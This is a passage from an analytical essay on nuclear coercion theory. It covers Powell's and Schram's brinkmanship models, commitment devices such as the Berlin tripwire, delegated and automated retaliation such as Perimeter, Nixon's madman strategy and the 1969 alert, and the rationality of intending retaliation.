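A state's bid in this model also depends on reputation, because a state holds on longer if its opponent thinks it is tough and gives up sooner if it thinks its opponent is tough. Suppose a state's real resolve is 10 percent, but its opponent thinks there is an even chance that it exceeds 31 percent. The opponent's reputation is still centred on 10 percent. By Powell's formula, the first state now stays until the risk reaches 5 percent instead of 2.5. An opponent with a real resolve of 31 percent also quits at 5 percent, although it would have gone to almost 19 percent with equal reputations. The first state therefore outlasts opponents up to three times as resolute as it is.

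Powell had found something similar in models where the two sides take turns escalating. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. In a second model, from the following year, greater resolve sometimes makes a state less likely to win, and reducing misperception sometimes makes a crisis less stable. In the auction, by contrast, more resolve always means a higher bid. The common idea that the side that cares more will win is therefore reliable only when everyone knows which side cares more.

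The danger in the auction is greatest when the balance of resolve is least clear. Powell modeled a state with 10 percent resolve and varied its beliefs about the opponent. The risk was low when the state was 90 percent sure that the opponent's resolve was at most 10 percent, or 90 percent sure that it was at least 10 percent, and higher in between. He concluded that the calm of the later Cold War is a poor guide to crises with new nuclear states. By then, as the political scientist Richard Betts has argued, each superpower had learned from the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba how far it could push the other. Two governments in their first nuclear crisis have no such experience.

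Betts described Schelling's strategy as one of maximising risk, and some critics have treated the caution of real leaders as evidence against it. Powell replies that no state in the model is eager for danger, and that each raises the risk reluctantly because it is even more reluctant to give way. The reply is fair, but it makes the model harder to test, since leaders who only want to avoid war also act cautiously.

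### Faster danger, the same total risk

*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff 1986) showed that, in this kind of model, making the risk rise faster neither gives a state an advantage nor makes the crisis more dangerous. States care about the total risk and not about time, so they leave sooner if it grows faster. A state that quits when the total risk reaches 2.5 percent will stay about two and a half days if the risk is 1 percent a day, and about half a day if it is 5 percent a day.

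The result also implies that better safeguards, by slowing the growth of the danger, would make crises longer but no safer.

Nalebuff's result requires that states can leave at any moment and that delay alone does no harm. Neither assumption is quite true. Governments need time to notice a danger, agree on a concession and get it to the other side, and half a day may not be enough. Risk can also rise in large steps. In Schelling's chess game, the first throw of the die carries a risk of about 17 percent, so a player who would like to stop at 2.5 percent must either stay out or accept far more. For these reasons, a fast crisis is probably more dangerous than a slow one, even if the theorem implies otherwise for idealised players.

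The states in the model also cannot change how fast the risk rises. Powell points out that a state that expected to win at the current level of fighting would want to slow that rise so it could keep winning in comparative safety. He left that possibility to later work because it would greatly complicate the mathematics.

### Small nuclear states and missile defence

Powell built the auction into a longer game between the United States and a small nuclear state. The United States first decides whether to intervene against the small state, which then decides whether to resist. The bidding starts only if it resists. When intervention would threaten the survival of the small state's regime, its leaders will nearly always accept more risk than Washington. Both sides know this, so the United States stays out. A few nuclear weapons can therefore protect a weak government from overthrow, even though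 using them would bring its destruction. When less is at stake, it may be unclear which side cares more, and a crisis can follow.

A missile defence would reduce what the United States loses if a crisis gets out of control, but it would not change how that happens. If the defence removes a share *e* of the expected damage, the United States acts as if its resolve were (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*). With the payoffs used above, a 50 percent effective defence raises resolve from 10 percent to 19 percent, and a 90 percent effective defence raises it to 69 percent. The United States becomes more willing to intervene and its opponent more willing to back down, although Powell found that these effects stay small until the defence is very good.

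The risk of a nuclear attack also goes up, even if nobody overestimates how well the defence works. The United States pushes harder because it is better protected, and an opponent that was clearly more resolute may no longer be. In Powell's calculations, the chance of an attack keeps rising as the defence improves, and falls below its original level only when the defence is almost flawless. Even the chance that a weapon gets through and hits the United States rises at first.

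Powell assumes in these calculations that the opponent starts with a strong reputation for resolve. If everyone instead expected the opponent to give way, the same logic suggests that a defence would make the balance clearer and the crisis safer.

### Limited retaliation

Strategists have also looked for a way to make nuclear threats credible without relying on a loss of control. *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell 1989) models a strategy in which a state inflicts limited damage to make its threat of further punishment more credible. The state might destroy a military base or a small city and leave everything else standing. Because the enemy still has a great deal to lose, it has a reason to stop, or to keep any retaliation to a similar scale. An all-out attack would remove both reasons. Each step is a deliberate, limited choice, so the strategy avoids the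 objection that a secure power would never choose to launch everything.

Suppose the same state, which gains 10 by prevailing and loses 10 by submitting, carries out one limited strike and loses 8 when the enemy responds with a strike of the same size. One side then gives up. Striking is better than submitting if the chance that the enemy gives up is above 8/20, or 40 percent. If the strikes are smaller and the state loses only 2 from the enemy's response, the chance has to exceed only 10 percent, but smaller strikes also put less pressure on the enemy.

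This arithmetic may explain why Powell found that states prefer smaller and less destructive options, and why having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely, since a government that has only a terrible option may never use it. He also found that a state benefits from being able to hit the enemy's forces even if this cannot reduce the total damage the enemy can do, and that uncertainty may considerably strengthen deterrence.

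The case for small strikes depends on both governments keeping the exchange limited. If there is a 5 percent chance that the strikes will lead to all-out war, with a loss of 190, the state needs a 58 percent chance that the enemy will otherwise yield, instead of 10 percent, before striking is better than submitting. If the chance of all-out war is above 9 percent, submitting is better even when the enemy is otherwise certain to yield.

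Washington considered the strategy during the Berlin crisis, when a study by Schelling reached President Kennedy. According to a contributor to the roundtable *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, its logic required the president to fire a limited nuclear strike at Soviet territory if the West was losing, to show how serious he was. The contributor doubts that Moscow would have understood, because it is hard to judge the size and nature of an attack after any nuclear explosion. Soviet leaders might have thought that a regional or general war had begun. Nobody knows how large this danger would be, since no two states have fought a limited nuclear exchange.

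Powell's 1990 book shows that limited retaliation and brinkmanship are fundamentally similar. In both, a state accepts a growing risk or growing harm in the hope that its opponent will give in first. In brinkmanship it accepts a rising risk of uncontrolled escalation, and in limited retaliation it accepts actual destruction. But brinkmanship requires a real chance that leaders will lose control, while limited retaliation requires them to keep it under extreme fear. A state that relies on limited strikes may also run the risk of uncontrolled escalation, even if it doesn't intend to.

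### Military power and nuclear risk

In the auction model, a state with overwhelming forces on the spot bids the same way as one with none. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell attributed this largely to how theorists had set up their models, and thought it did not match choices that leaders had faced in real crises. Using more force involves a trade-off between power and risk, because it improves a state's chance of winning on the ground but may also raise the chance that the fighting ends in nuclear war.

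A simple example shows how nuclear risk can shape an attack. A challenger gains 10 if it wins, gains nothing if it fails or does not attack, and loses 190 in a nuclear war. A small attack succeeds half the time, while a large one succeeds 80 percent of the time but carries three times the risk of nuclear war.

| Nuclear risk of small / large attack | Value of small attack | Value of large attack | Best choice |
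|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% / 1.5% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Large attack |
| 1% / 3% | 3.1 | 2.1 | Small attack |
| 3% / 9% | −0.9 | −9.8 | No attack |

When extra force adds little danger, the challenger uses a lot of it. As extra force adds more danger, the challenger switches to a small attack and eventually does nothing. The switch to less force also occurs in Powell's general model, where conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. Powell also found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

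Both findings bear on the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If both sides have nuclear forces so secure that neither expects a small war to become a nuclear one, they may feel freer to fight small wars. From the bottom of the table to the top, the nuclear balance becomes safer, and the challenger goes from no attack to a small one and then to a large one. A government that makes its deterrent more stable may thus deter a narrower range of attacks. But greater stability does not always bring more small wars, because at the top of the table it replaces them with larger ones. The effect depends on how sharp the trade-off was to begin with.

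Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested the paradox statistically on militarised disputes between states. He reports support for it after controlling for confounding factors, and he sees a dilemma for officials who want strategic stability. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, extends the idea to wars in which nuclear powers back non-nuclear states. Park argues that the conflicts of 2025 show that nuclear deterrence limits escalation and so leaves room for intense conventional fighting below that limit. These conflicts fit the paradox, but the same wars might have broken out without nuclear weapons, as many wars did before 1945.

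A state may also soften the trade-off by choosing its operations carefully. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional coercion in nuclear crises, argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a conventional option that would succeed militarily without crossing the thresholds it wants to stay below. The opponent then has to decide whether to escalate. But the challenger may not know where the opponent's thresholds lie.

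### Long wars and short ones

In Powell's 2015 model, sending more forces always raises the nuclear danger. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025), the danger instead grows the longer two nuclear powers fight, because there are more chances for an accident, or an attack that damages the enemy's command system, to set off a nuclear exchange. Wars between evenly matched armies are the most dangerous in this model because they tend to last longer.

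Schram treats a war as a process that can end in two ways, each with its own rate. It ends in a nuclear exchange at a rate *n*, which is higher when, for example, the two sides have delegated or automated more of their launch decisions. It ends conventionally at a rate *a*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and *a* sets the general pace. This second rate is lowest when *p* is one half. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is the first rate as a share of both:

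*n* / (*n* + *a*/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

With *n* = 0.1 and *a* = 1, an even war has a conventional rate of 1/0.25, or 4, and the chance of nuclear war is 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4 percent. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the conventional rate is about 11.1 and the chance of nuclear war falls to about 0.9 percent. The risk of nuclear war is the same if the defender has only a 10 percent chance of winning, because the war is just as short.

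The defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which fixes *p*. The challenger then decides whether to mount a challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight. For deterrence to work, the challenger must expect a war to leave it worse off, and the defender must be willing to fight one. Suppose that for both sides the prize is worth *v*, fighting costs *c* per unit of time, and a nuclear exchange costs *N*. If the challenger expects a fight, it holds back when *p* is at least *av*/(*c* + *nN*). The defender fights when *p* is at least 1 − *av*/(*c* + *nN*). More nuclear danger lowers the first threshold and raises the second. With *a* = 1, *c* = 20 and *N* = 200, the defender needs the following chance of winning to deter an attack.

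| Nuclear rate *n* | Valuable prize (*v* = 15) | Minor prize (*v* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 80% |

Without nuclear weapons, the challenger would fight for the valuable prize unless the defender had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. A moderate nuclear risk lowers that threshold to 50 percent by making the challenger more afraid of war. The higher risk lowers it to 37.5 percent, but it also frightens the defender, who will not fight with less than a 62.5 percent chance of winning. A defender with a weaker army than that cannot deter the challenger, who knows it will meet no resistance. For the minor prize, the defender's unwillingness to fight limits deterrence from the start, and every increase in nuclear risk makes the defender less willing.

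Raising the shared risk of nuclear war helps a defender only if the other side believes the defender would fight anyway. Schram thinks this condition held for West Germany, which both blocs valued highly, but that the opposite was true of many Cold War disputes outside Europe. This result qualifies Schelling's claim that an army can deter even though it expects to lose. Schram also finds that wars become less frequent as the nuclear danger grows, but some are avoided because the defender gives up what is in dispute.

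Schram's emphasis on time leads him to disagree with Powell about restraint. A state that expects to fight under nuclear risk has a reason to keep the war short, and a very large force may do this better than a small one. Schram's main illustration is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops crushed the revolution in eight days. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev answered that it had all happened so quickly that perhaps they had no time. His answer doesn't show why he sent so many troops, and Schram admits that a government has many reasons to end a revolt fast. Schram also accepts that Powell's model fits the restraint in the 1999 war between India and Pakistan at Kargil in Kashmir. Both effects may well be real, and which is stronger would depend on whether the danger in a particular war comes mainly from its scale or its duration.

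Schram's results also depend on what his model lets each side do. Only the defender can arm, and Schram notes that some results would not always hold if the challenger could arm too. Neither side can stop a war once it has started. The model is limited to disputes that threaten neither side's existence, which rules out deliberate nuclear attack. Without that limit, a lopsided war could be the most dangerous kind, because the side losing quickly might use its nuclear weapons on purpose. The model also does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear danger arose without a conventional war.

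In a version of the model where the challenger does not know how much the defender cares, Schram compares two ways for the defender to prove its resolve. In Powell's 2015 model, as Schram describes it, the defender can raise the nuclear risk of a possible war. This harms the defender only if war comes, so one with little resolve can do the same, and a determined one can set itself apart only by sometimes fighting. The other way is to buy troops and weapons, which cost money even if peace lasts. A determined defender can buy more of them than an irresolute one would be willing to pay for, so the challenger can recognize its resolve without a war.

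## Giving up control: commitment, delegation, automation and feigned madness

A defender can show its resolve by spending money on troops. It can also arrange matters so that, once challenged, it would lose more by backing down or could not back down at all. In his 1959 lecture, Ellsberg named four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg said Hitler appeared irrational because he was.

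A commitment device is an arrangement that removes or penalises the option of backing down. The classic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it to show the enemy that it can't retreat. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, models this as a game in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, each loses 5. When neither knows what the other will do, each escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. If one side first burns its bridge in full view of the other, it can only escalate. The other side would then lose 5 by escalating but only 1 by holding back, so it holds back, and the side that burned its bridge gains 1.

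This works only if the opponent can still retreat. With these payoffs, burning your bridge is worth the gamble if the chance that he has burned his at the same moment is below about 23 percent. If a clash means a loss of 500 instead of 5, the limit drops to about 0.2 percent. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack, and he left the enemy a way to run when he had to attack a hill.

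### Troops who would have to die

Stationing American soldiers in Europe during the Cold War worked somewhat like burning a bridge behind an army, because it made it harder for the United States to stay out of a war there. According to Schelling, when the administration asked Congress for authority to keep divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued that they would leave Moscow in no doubt that an attack would automatically involve the United States, not that they could beat a superior Soviet army. The extreme case was West Berlin, where about 7,000 of the 12,000 Western allied troops were American. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote of what such a force could do, and he thought their deaths would guarantee that the fighting did not stop in Berlin.

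Slantchev adds that such a force works like a plate-glass window, because an attacker has to come in strength to overrun it and so can't pretend to be doing something else. The target of the threat needs to see where the troops are and that they cannot escape. Berlin was ideal in this respect because the Western sectors were small, sharply defined and surrounded.

Anything outside the sectors was less safe. When East Germany put up the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Western governments were able to interpret their obligation to the city as a whole as not requiring them to knock the Wall down. Opponents can also advance by steps too small to set off the response. Schelling calls this salami tactics. His example is a child told not to go in the water, who dangles his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

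Schelling says that even a full assault on the West Berlin garrison would have committed Washington only to "action of some sort". The trip-wire made a war likely but left to chance whether it would become nuclear. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, however, argued in 2021 that small deployments do not reliably deter, because an attacker may expect to seize what he wants quickly and a few deaths need not bring the protector into a large war. The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, which fits Schelling's account, but the Soviets may simply never have thought the city worth a war.

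A weaker ally can also make it hard for its protector to back out. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist mainland. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so he faced a military disaster if the island fell, and the United States had to choose between rescuing him and being seen to desert him. This left the United States with a commitment that, in Schelling's view, it might have preferred not to have.

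### Threats made in public

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then failing to carry it out. The political scientist James Fearon introduced the term in 1994. For audience costs to make a threat more credible, the target has to see that the leader made it openly, and believe that voters, or colleagues who could remove him, would punish him for backing down.

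A small penalty for yielding can change a leader's choice only if the outcomes are already close in value. Powell's vulnerable defender lost 8 by yielding and 10 by attacking, so a political penalty of just over 2 would make attacking the better choice. If nuclear war means a loss of 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 992, which is more than any electorate can impose. A public threat can still raise the risk a leader will accept. In the earlier example of a state with 10 percent resolve, a penalty that doubled its loss from submitting, from 10 to 20, would raise its resolve to 15 percent.

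States can put their international reputation at stake in the same way. Schelling reads the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, as a public ritual that strengthened the obligation it announced. Its main audience was in Moscow and Beijing. He warned that passing such resolutions for every small piece of the world would "cheapen the currency".

Public statements may bind officials as well as politicians. On October 22, 1962, Kennedy announced that Soviet missiles had been discovered in Cuba and said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from the island as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This contradicted his policy of matching the response to the provocation. Schelling did not know whether Kennedy meant it, but thought it inconceivable that he had told his senior officials to ignore that part of the speech.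 Just stating the policy must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a single missile had been fired.

Leaders know about audience costs too, which weakens them as a form of commitment. A careful leader words a threat loosely so that he can retreat, and the opponent notices. The public may also care more about staying out of a war than about whether its president is consistent. The historian Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. And if both leaders have taken a public stand, both will find it harder to back down.

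### Handing over the decision

A leader who would hesitate to carry out a nuclear threat may give the decision to someone who would not. Schelling lists the forms this idea took in American debate: giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, because they would be less reluctant to use them against an invader, or letting field commanders decide. Sending a senior general to a threatened place can hint that the general has been given this authority. In France, some commentators proposed putting the country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control.

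Smaller states without nuclear weapons had given up much of their control over whether to fight. In April 1940 the Swiss authorities told every soldier that the country would fight if attacked, and that any order to the contrary, from any source, was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it. Schelling thought both measures were meant mainly for discipline and morale, but might also help convince an invader that the country would fight.

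*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. Apart from any use in coercion, delegation helps secure a second strike by ensuring that somebody can still retaliate if an attack kills the president. Washington kept its early instructions secret, but delegation can make a first-use threat more believable only if the opponent knows about it and thinks the officer given the authority is more willing to fire than the president.

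Slantchev points out that a ruler used to total control may not believe that a president really cannot back down. He may then push on, expecting a concession that nobody can make. The officer given authority to act may be more cautious than the president. He may also be bolder and misread what is happening in front of him, and the president may be unable to take back that authority in time. An opponent who is considering giving in has to trust the officer as well as the president.

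### Machines that retaliate

Automatic retaliation would remove any chance of hesitation. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would be buried thousands of feet underground and connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. In a more ambitious version, the government would publish a list of lesser Soviet offences that would also trigger it.

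This doomsday machine met several of Kahn's criteria for a deterrent very well. It was frightening, persuasive and cheap for what it did. He rejected it anyway because nobody could control it once it was running, and a single failure would kill everyone. He wanted partly to embarrass people who thought that a more terrible and more certain threat must always be better.

False alarms are the practical objection. Slantchev explains that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a small or scattered attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. Suppose the machine would prevent one challenge every ten years, and that yielding to a challenge means a loss of 8 while nuclear war means a loss of 1,000. The machine then prevents an average loss of 0.8 a year. If a false alarm started a nuclear war more often than about once in 1,250 years, the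 average loss from those wars would be greater than the loss prevented.

A doomsday machine can deter an enemy only if he knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built such a machine but has not yet announced it when American bombers are already on their way. The title character points out, in a line quoted in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that "the whole point of this Doomsday Machine is lost" if it stays secret. An enemy who has never heard of the machine expects the same consequences from an attack as before, so he is just as likely to attack, and the result is worse if he does.

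Announcing that a nuclear response is automatic is not enough to convince an opponent. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling notes that Khrushchev may have had no missiles able to reach Washington at the time. An opponent would have to see that the system works and, much harder, that its owner has no hidden way to switch it off. Letting the opponent inspect the system would also show him how to disable or deceive it.

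The Soviet Union later built the closest thing to such a machine, Perimeter, also known in the West as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, somebody first had to turn it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

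American bombers on airborne alert, by contrast, flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a broken radio link made them turn back. Under Perimeter, a broken link together with signs of an explosion moved the Soviet Union closer to launching. The American rule guarded against a mistaken attack but accepted some risk of failing to retaliate, and Perimeter did the reverse.

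Perimeter could not have coerced anyone during the Cold War, because the Soviet government kept it secret and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. It probably served to reassure Soviet leaders. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. It also did not make a threat to strike first more credible, because it would launch only after a nuclear weapon had gone off on Soviet soil.

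In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should develop its own Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz think that tying a nuclear threat to an automated system could make it more believable, because a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account. Their survey experiments gave this some support, but they call such systems incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them. Philosophers separately dispute whether a government could rationally build one.

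### The uses of madness

A government with no such machine can try to look as though it might act without weighing the consequences. Kahn called this the rationality of irrationality. He illustrated it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A skilful player arrives visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast. The other driver swerves if he sees this, but the cars may crash if he isn't looking or has just thrown out his own wheel.

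In 1959 Ellsberg gave a lecture in Boston on feigned madness, which his bibliography, *Decision Theory*, lists as "The Political Uses of Madness". His example was Hitler, who had taken over Austria and then Czechoslovakia in the late 1930s largely by threatening to destroy them. In Ellsberg's later account, quoted in The Dissenter's *Kissinger Vs. 'The Most Dangerous Man In America'*, Hitler deliberately made his opponents think him irrational and unpredictable. This worked for a while because he really was reckless, and then "it brought the world down around him". Ellsberg insisted that he had not been recommending the tactic. His letter to the Harvard student newspaper at the time, *Berlin Revisited*, partly supports him. In it he described all six of his lectures as an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining, and denied drawing any lesson from Munich for the Berlin crisis then under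 way.

Ellsberg had also spoken to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard that year. When the two met in 1970, Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, said he had learned more from Ellsberg than from anyone else about bargaining, which Ellsberg found chilling. The historian Jeffrey Kimball argues, however, that Nixon came to the idea independently of Ellsberg, partly by watching how Eisenhower had handled Korea.

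Schelling doubted that a democracy could keep up an appearance of impetuosity while having to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy. He also thought that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence shouldn't have to rely on guesses about its president's temper. But he noticed that seeming unreasonable can protect a state from threats, because a threat doesn't work on someone who can't understand it. British and American diplomats trying to frighten Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, were apparently unsure that he understood what they were saying.

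### The alert of October 1969

Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled in his memoirs that Nixon had described the plan to him and named it the Madman Theory. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. In 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further, according to a record of the conversation published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

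The best-known attempt at feigned madness began on October 13, 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the bomber force, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), required actions "discernible to the Soviets" that "should not be threatening", and began by halting training flights. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, report that nuclear bombers stayed on higher alert for nearly three weeks, while air defences, tactical aircraft and missile submarines in the Pacific also raised their readiness. Late in the month eighteen B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north.

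Almost nobody carrying out the alert knew its purpose. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird was due to meet the Joint Chiefs on October 20, and his briefing papers, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, included the question of whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had noticed anything. A week later the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern, and no trace of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. On November 6 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Laird it was hard to measure the operation's success because its objectives were unknown.

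Historians do not entirely agree about those objectives. The usual view is that Nixon wanted Moscow to fear a nuclear attack on North Vietnam and so press Hanoi to negotiate. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. They also raised the possibility that Nixon meant to deter a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities, which intelligence reports suggested Moscow was considering. No such strike came, but no evidence links that to the alert.

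If the alert was meant to influence the Vietnam War, it failed. Hanoi conceded nothing, and the war went on for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* gives possible reasons: Soviet leaders may not have cared, may have had less influence in Hanoi than Nixon thought, or may not have noticed. The alert was also poorly suited to making Nixon look unhinged, because it was designed to be visible but not threatening and was kept from the American public. Soviet officials would have had to notice a change in flying schedules, connect it with Vietnam, and conclude that Nixon was becoming irrational.

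Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective. They found that commanders fought some of the President's orders, ignored or manipulated others, and carried out some more vigorously than he had asked, in line with the interests of their own organisations. Much of what Soviet intelligence could have seen therefore reflected the habits of the American military, and even by studying it carefully they could have learned little about Nixon's state of mind.

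### Kinds of madness

One failed alert is not enough to show whether a reputation for madness can work. The political scientist Roseanne McManus argued in 2019 that it depends on the kind of madness opponents perceive. They may think a leader calculates rationally but has extreme preferences, such as a willingness to accept enormous losses for a piece of territory, or they may think he does not weigh consequences at all. They may also see either trait as limited to one dispute or present in everything he does. McManus illustrated the argument with Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. She concluded that extreme preferences about a single dispute help most in bargaining, because opponents can believe the leader's threats and also expect that concessions could satisfy him.

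Her later statistical work found that leaders with a reputation for madness did worse at deterring challenges in general. In crises the reputation sometimes hurt them too, though it could help under some conditions. Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge reviewed the historical record in 2020 and thought that madman tactics typically fail because targets miss the message, don't believe it, or believe it but don't think giving in would make them safe. Joshua Schwartz was more favourable in 2023. He found that being thought mad helped leaders bargain but substantially hurt them with their own public.

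In *The Limits of Madman Theory*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2025, McManus noted that Khrushchev, Nixon, Saddam, Gaddafi and Donald Trump had all failed to win coercive disputes by seeming mad. Khrushchev failed even though he had convinced Dulles, who thought him "essentially emotional" and capable of irrational acts. Trump, she argued, weakened the tactic by talking about it, because someone who says he is pretending to be mad is plainly calculating. These failures suggest that the tactic works poorly, but leaders may turn to it when they have little else to bargain with, in which case they would often lose anyway.

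Other recent writing focuses more on the danger. In a 2026 essay summarised by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Thomas Reifer returns to Ellsberg's lecture and warns that several world leaders are now acting mad on purpose, at a time when more armed conflicts are under way than at any point since 1945. He worries that this could end in a global war. That could happen whether or not the act wins any concessions.

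### Trusting a madman to stop

Schelling wrote that the threat "One more step and I shoot" must come with the unspoken assurance that if you stop, I won't shoot. A leader who seems mad may make the threat more believable but leave the other side unable to trust the assurance.

The target in the earlier example gains 10 if it defies the threat and avoids war, and loses 190 if war comes. The chance of war is *q* if it defies and *a* even if it complies. On average, defying is worth 10 − 200*q* and complying is worth −190*a*, so the target complies only when *q* is greater than 0.05 + 0.95*a*.

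| How the target sees the threatener | Chance of war if it defies | Chance of war if it complies | Risk needed to make it comply | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane and cautious | 2% | 0% | 5% | Defies |
| Extreme about this dispute only | 20% | 2% | 6.9% | Complies |
| Dangerous whatever happens | 20% | 18% | 22.1% | Defies |

The two leaders thought mad frighten the target equally, but only one gets what he wants. Fear of further demands has a similar effect. If complying would avoid war but the target expects to lose 20 more to a second demand, the risk of war needed to make it comply rises from 5 to 15 percent.

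Garrisons and machines make it easier to reassure a target that it won't be harmed if it holds back. The troops in Berlin did nothing as long as nobody attacked them, and every quiet year gave more reason to expect that to continue. A machine with a published trigger is similarly predictable, apart from false alarms. Reassurance is harder in compellence, because the target has to give something up first and then wait to see whether the threatener stops.

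Nixon tried to deal with this by seeming like a man whom one particular war had pushed too far, and who would calm down once it ended. The writer Jonathan Stevenson argued in 2017 that North Korea had no reason to expect Trump to calm down, because making threats seemed to be his normal behavior.

A target that thinks complying won't make it safe may go beyond refusing and attack first. Even where a secure second-strike force rules that out, the target can build more weapons or find allies before the next crisis. If states respond in these ways to leaders they think are mad, that may help explain why McManus found that a reputation for madness is bad for general deterrence.

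## Whether it can be rational to intend an irrational act

Garrisons, delegated launch authority and doomsday machines make a threat more believable by changing what will happen after a challenge. A government might hope to get the same result without such measures by sincerely deciding now that it will retaliate. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether a rational government could make that decision, even though it would have every reason to change its mind once the challenge came.

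### When it pays to be committed

Suppose a state that makes no threat faces a challenge with probability *q* and loses *L* by yielding to it. Its expected loss is *qL*. If it commits itself to a nuclear response, the chance of a challenge falls to *r*, but a challenge now means war and a loss of *D*. Its expected loss is then *rD*, and commitment pays when

*rD* < *qL*, or *r* < *qL*/*D*.

With *q* = 0.5, *L* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the state expects to lose 5 without a commitment, so *r* must fall below 0.5 percent. The threshold would be 5 percent if war meant a loss of only 100, and 0.05 percent if it meant a loss of 10,000. For a government that thinks no gain could make up for the destruction of its country, no *r* above zero is low enough.

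Nobody can measure *r*. Even if every crisis carried the same risk, a state would need to go through about 600 of them without a failure to be 95 percent confident that *r* was below 0.5 percent. Mistakes about *r* can also lead to far larger losses than mistakes about *q*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, committing itself can reduce this state's expected loss by at most 10. But if the state thinks *r* is 0.1 percent when it is really 2 percent, its expected loss is 20 instead of the 1 it calculated, and four times its expected loss from making no threat.

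The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) describes a cautious form of this trade-off. Someone who would rather live under Soviet domination than die in a nuclear war might prefer a policy that made war less likely and domination more likely, provided the chance of domination did not rise by much more than the chance of war fell. The inequality goes further when *D* is a hundred times *L*. It implies that the state should give up its commitment even if this makes yielding 40 percentage points more likely and war only half a point less likely.

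The inequality compares two policies before any challenge. Once a challenge has come, the state loses far less by yielding than by fighting, so the threat is not subgame perfect. An intention, unlike a commitment device, leaves the state free to yield.

### Kavka's paradoxes

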